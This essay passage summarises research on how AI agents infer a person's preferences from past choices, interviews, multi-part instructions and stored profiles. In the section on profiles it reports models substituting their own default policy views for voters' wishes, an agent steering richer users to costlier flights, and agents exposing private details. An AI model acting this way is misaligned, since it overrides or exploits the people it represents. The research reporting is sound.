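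How much a choice reveals depends on the options. Suppose a traveller paid $400 for a nonstop flight when a flight with a three-hour layover cost $340. If nothing else differed, avoiding the layover was worth at least $60 to them, or $20 an hour. On another trip they took a three-hour layover for $350 instead of paying $500 for a nonstop, so an hour was worth at most $50. Together, the two choices put the value of their time between $20 and $50 an hour. A third trip on which the nonstop flight was also the cheapest would not narrow that range.

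Ordinary records are less informative than this, because they usually list only what someone bought. If the record leaves out the $340 alternative, the $400 ticket is weak evidence of what the traveller would pay to avoid a layover. The circumstances may also have been different, perhaps because an employer paid for the ticket or the traveller had a child with them.

Even so, a person's choices can be more informative than a label that describes them. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained six language models on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between random pairs of proposals. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The models predicted choices outside their training data more accurately than a rule that assumed people always prefer the proposals of the candidate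 who shares their declared political orientation.

He trained the models themselves, which someone typing a prompt into a commercial agent usually can't do. But an agent can often take examples in its prompt, as it did in the lottery experiment, and the result suggests what it might learn from them. For example, if a left-wing voter repeatedly chose Bolsonaro's proposals on one issue, those choices would reveal a preference that isn't apparent from the voter's declared orientation.

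When someone faces a new kind of decision, such as buying a first home or choosing a care home for a parent, the agent has no past choices of that kind to learn from, and the closest ones may be misleading. A person who always books the cheapest hotel room doesn't necessarily want the cheapest care home. Past choices also reveal little about what people would refuse, because most people have never been offered those options. A gym user who has never removed another customer from a waiting list may never have been able to.

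If there are no past choices, the agent can ask the principal to judge invented cases. GPT-4 did this in one version of Li and colleagues' interviews, for example by describing an imaginary article and asking whether the person would read it. For email addresses, only this kind of interview helped GPT-4 predict people's judgments significantly better than it did with no information about them. For articles, people who answered open-ended questions gave GPT-4 significantly more useful information than people who spent their time labelling existing articles.

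The difference may arise because people can describe their reading tastes more easily than exactly which email addresses they would accept. Someone can convey their preferences about hundreds of articles by naming the online forums they visit, but they may not know whether they would accept a plus sign in an address until they see one.

### One long instruction or several short ones

Longer instructions avoid interruptions and keep a person's past choices private, but the person has to think of everything worth mentioning, and the agent has to follow it all. Timing also matters, because a model may do much worse when it gets the same information in pieces rather than all at once.

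Laban and colleagues took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database or solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. In the split version of one arithmetic problem, a simulated user first asks how long a child will take to make 60 snowballs, then gives one detail per message, such as how many snowballs the child makes in an hour or how quickly they melt. The researchers ran over 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

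The models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages. When they received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original score, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several messages rather than from rewording it.

Models often answered before they had enough information, guessed the missing details, and then built on their wrong answers. Their best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. In a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

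Repeating the information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the complete instruction and 59.1 when it came in pieces. Restating everything in a final message raised the score to 76.6. But when GPT-4o got the same pieces together in a single opening message, it scored 90.9. Someone who has worked out what they want over several messages may therefore get better results by starting a new conversation with everything in one prompt.

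These results complicate the case for asking questions, because a principal who answers questions one at a time also gives the instruction in pieces. But an agent that asks and then waits avoids the premature answers that caused much of the trouble. Unlike someone answering questions, the simulated users supplied the next piece whether or not the model had asked for it, and they didn't point out mistakes as a person might.

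The 15 models also date from spring 2025 or earlier. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way of training models to wait for missing information and tests it on five models. It concludes that such training can largely close the gap in performance between complete and divided instructions.

### How many instructions an agent can follow

Listing every requirement at once can make the list too long for the agent to follow completely. Yang and colleagues found that stating every requirement reduces compliance, although omitting one usually reduces compliance with that requirement more. Later tests measure how quickly compliance falls, and the results depend heavily on the kind of instruction.

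Models can follow a long list of simple instructions, but they miss a larger share as the list grows. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored 5,993 reports from a 2025 benchmark that required models to include between 10 and 500 specified keywords in each report. With ten keywords, all 24 model configurations included at least 92% of them. With 500, the weakest included about 7% and the strongest 69%. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes this decline as a robust finding that several studies have replicated.

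When requirements are more varied, models start to fail with far fewer of them. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints at once, drawn from 36 types. Even the strongest model satisfied every constraint less than half the time when given seven, and 12 of the models fell below half with three or fewer. With eight constraints, models that met an individual constraint about 41% of the time met all eight only 5.7% of the time.

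If the models had met each constraint independently with a probability of 41%, they would have met all eight less than 0.1% of the time, far below the actual 5.7%. Successes must have been concentrated in certain models or prompts. An agent may therefore meet all eight of one person's requirements because they fit together easily, but fail on someone else's eight.

Instructions can also interfere with each other. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines of code within a length limit 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but 20% of the time when the prompt contained five other style rules. For Claude 3.5, the rates were 97% and 2%. These models are now old, but the results show that a model can follow a rule reliably when it is given alone and still often break it when it is part of a list.

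How much this matters depends on whether the agent has to satisfy the whole list. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) tested lists of 10 to 160 rules and found that hardly any answers followed every rule once there were 80. Even a model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, will follow them all in fewer than 2% of its answers.

An agent can usually miss a few of a person's tastes without much harm, since a flight that meets 76 of a traveller's 80 wishes is probably excellent, but breaking even one limit can be serious. A person with a long prompt might therefore repeat the few limits at the end. *Instruction Capacity* reviews earlier tests in which repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

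In most of these tests, the model must also write a single text that meets every requirement at once. A booking agent can search first and then check each flight against the list of requirements, which is probably easier. None of the tests covers that way of working, so they are a better guide to writing prompts for cover letters than for booking flights.

### Profiles that describe a person

With questions and longer instructions, the principal has to repeat the same information for each new kind of task. A stored profile spreads the effort across tasks. If a two-hour interview serves an agent for 500 tasks, it takes about 14 seconds of the principal's time per task. A good profile also leaves fewer questions worth asking. If it raises the agent's confidence about the nonstop flight from 70% to 96%, the agent no longer needs to interrupt the principal to ask.

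The contents of the profile make a large difference. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stand in for individual people during group discussions. The data came from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, who debated political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, and an AI mediator combined these into a draft statement for the group. Each person then wrote a critique, and the mediator revised the draft.

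The researchers trained models to write the critique in a person's place. Every version received the question, the person's opinion on it and the draft. Some versions also received the person's demographic details, such as age, region, income and past vote, while others received what the person had written about up to three other questions. The researchers scored each version by the probability it assigned to the critique the person actually wrote.

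The version with the person's own opinions and critiques on other questions did best, and adding demographics such as age and postcode made almost no difference. The version that replaced these writings with demographics did much worse.

Some of this advantage may come from style. Someone's earlier critiques show whether they write at length or make spelling mistakes, which helps a model predict the words of their next critique even if it learns nothing about their views. Consistent with this, a version given only how strongly the person agreed or disagreed with other proposals also did much worse than the version given full opinions, although agreement scores contain plenty of information about political views. Writing style doesn't help an agent book flights, so written statements may help such an agent less than this comparison suggests.

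The researchers also replaced everyone's critiques with ones from trained models to test whether the group would have ended up with a different statement. Another model estimated that the resulting statements would be about as acceptable to the group as those based on the real critiques, but no participant saw the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for simulating discussions and don't recommend replacing people in real decisions.

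The best-known interview-based profiles come from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which answered questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

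This measure adjusts for people's inconsistency, so it is higher than the share of answers the agents got right. If someone repeats 80% of their own answers two weeks later, an agent at the 85% level matches 68% of that person's answers. The adjustment makes sense for judging the agent, since a person's inconsistency limits how well any agent can predict them. But a principal who delegates 100 decisions to this agent would still see about 32 that differ from the ones they would have made. Survey questions also differ from most delegated tasks, because they ask about attitudes, offer a few fixed answers, and carry no consequences if the agent gets one wrong.

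An agent can also return to its defaults despite having a detailed profile. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models the biographies of 100 invented American voters and a list of policy proposals. In one condition, the model predicted how each voter would vote. In another, it estimated each policy's short-term and long-term benefits for the voter and chose accordingly. Political theorists call a representative who follows people's wishes a delegate and one who uses independent judgment about their interests a trustee.

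On policies that divide experts, the models' votes moved towards their own default positions when they gave more weight to long-term benefits. Claude Sonnet chose its default position for 57% of voters when it predicted their votes and for 72% when it judged their long-term interests. For GPT-4o, the figures were 63% and 83%. Across the models, support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%, even though the biographies had not changed.

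On policies where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, the same shift moved votes closer to expert opinion. Fulay and colleagues see this as a possible benefit of the trustee approach. But every model's default already agreed with the experts on these policies, so the experiment can't distinguish better judgment about a voter's interests from the model following its own default. Asking an agent to "choose what I would choose" makes more use of a principal's profile than asking it to "choose what's best for me", which invites the agent to substitute its own view.

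The more useful a profile is, the greater its privacy risk. An interview long enough to cover many tasks will include details that most of them don't require, and an agent may use those details anyway. Priyanshu and colleagues found that an agent recommended more expensive flights to richer users. The agent may also reveal the details to other people. A family emergency is a good reason for an agent to pay more for the next flight home, but mentioning the emergency while asking a travel company for a discount weakens the principal's bargaining position. A principal can limit these risks by giving the agent only the part of the profile that concerns travel, provided they can tell in advance which part that is.
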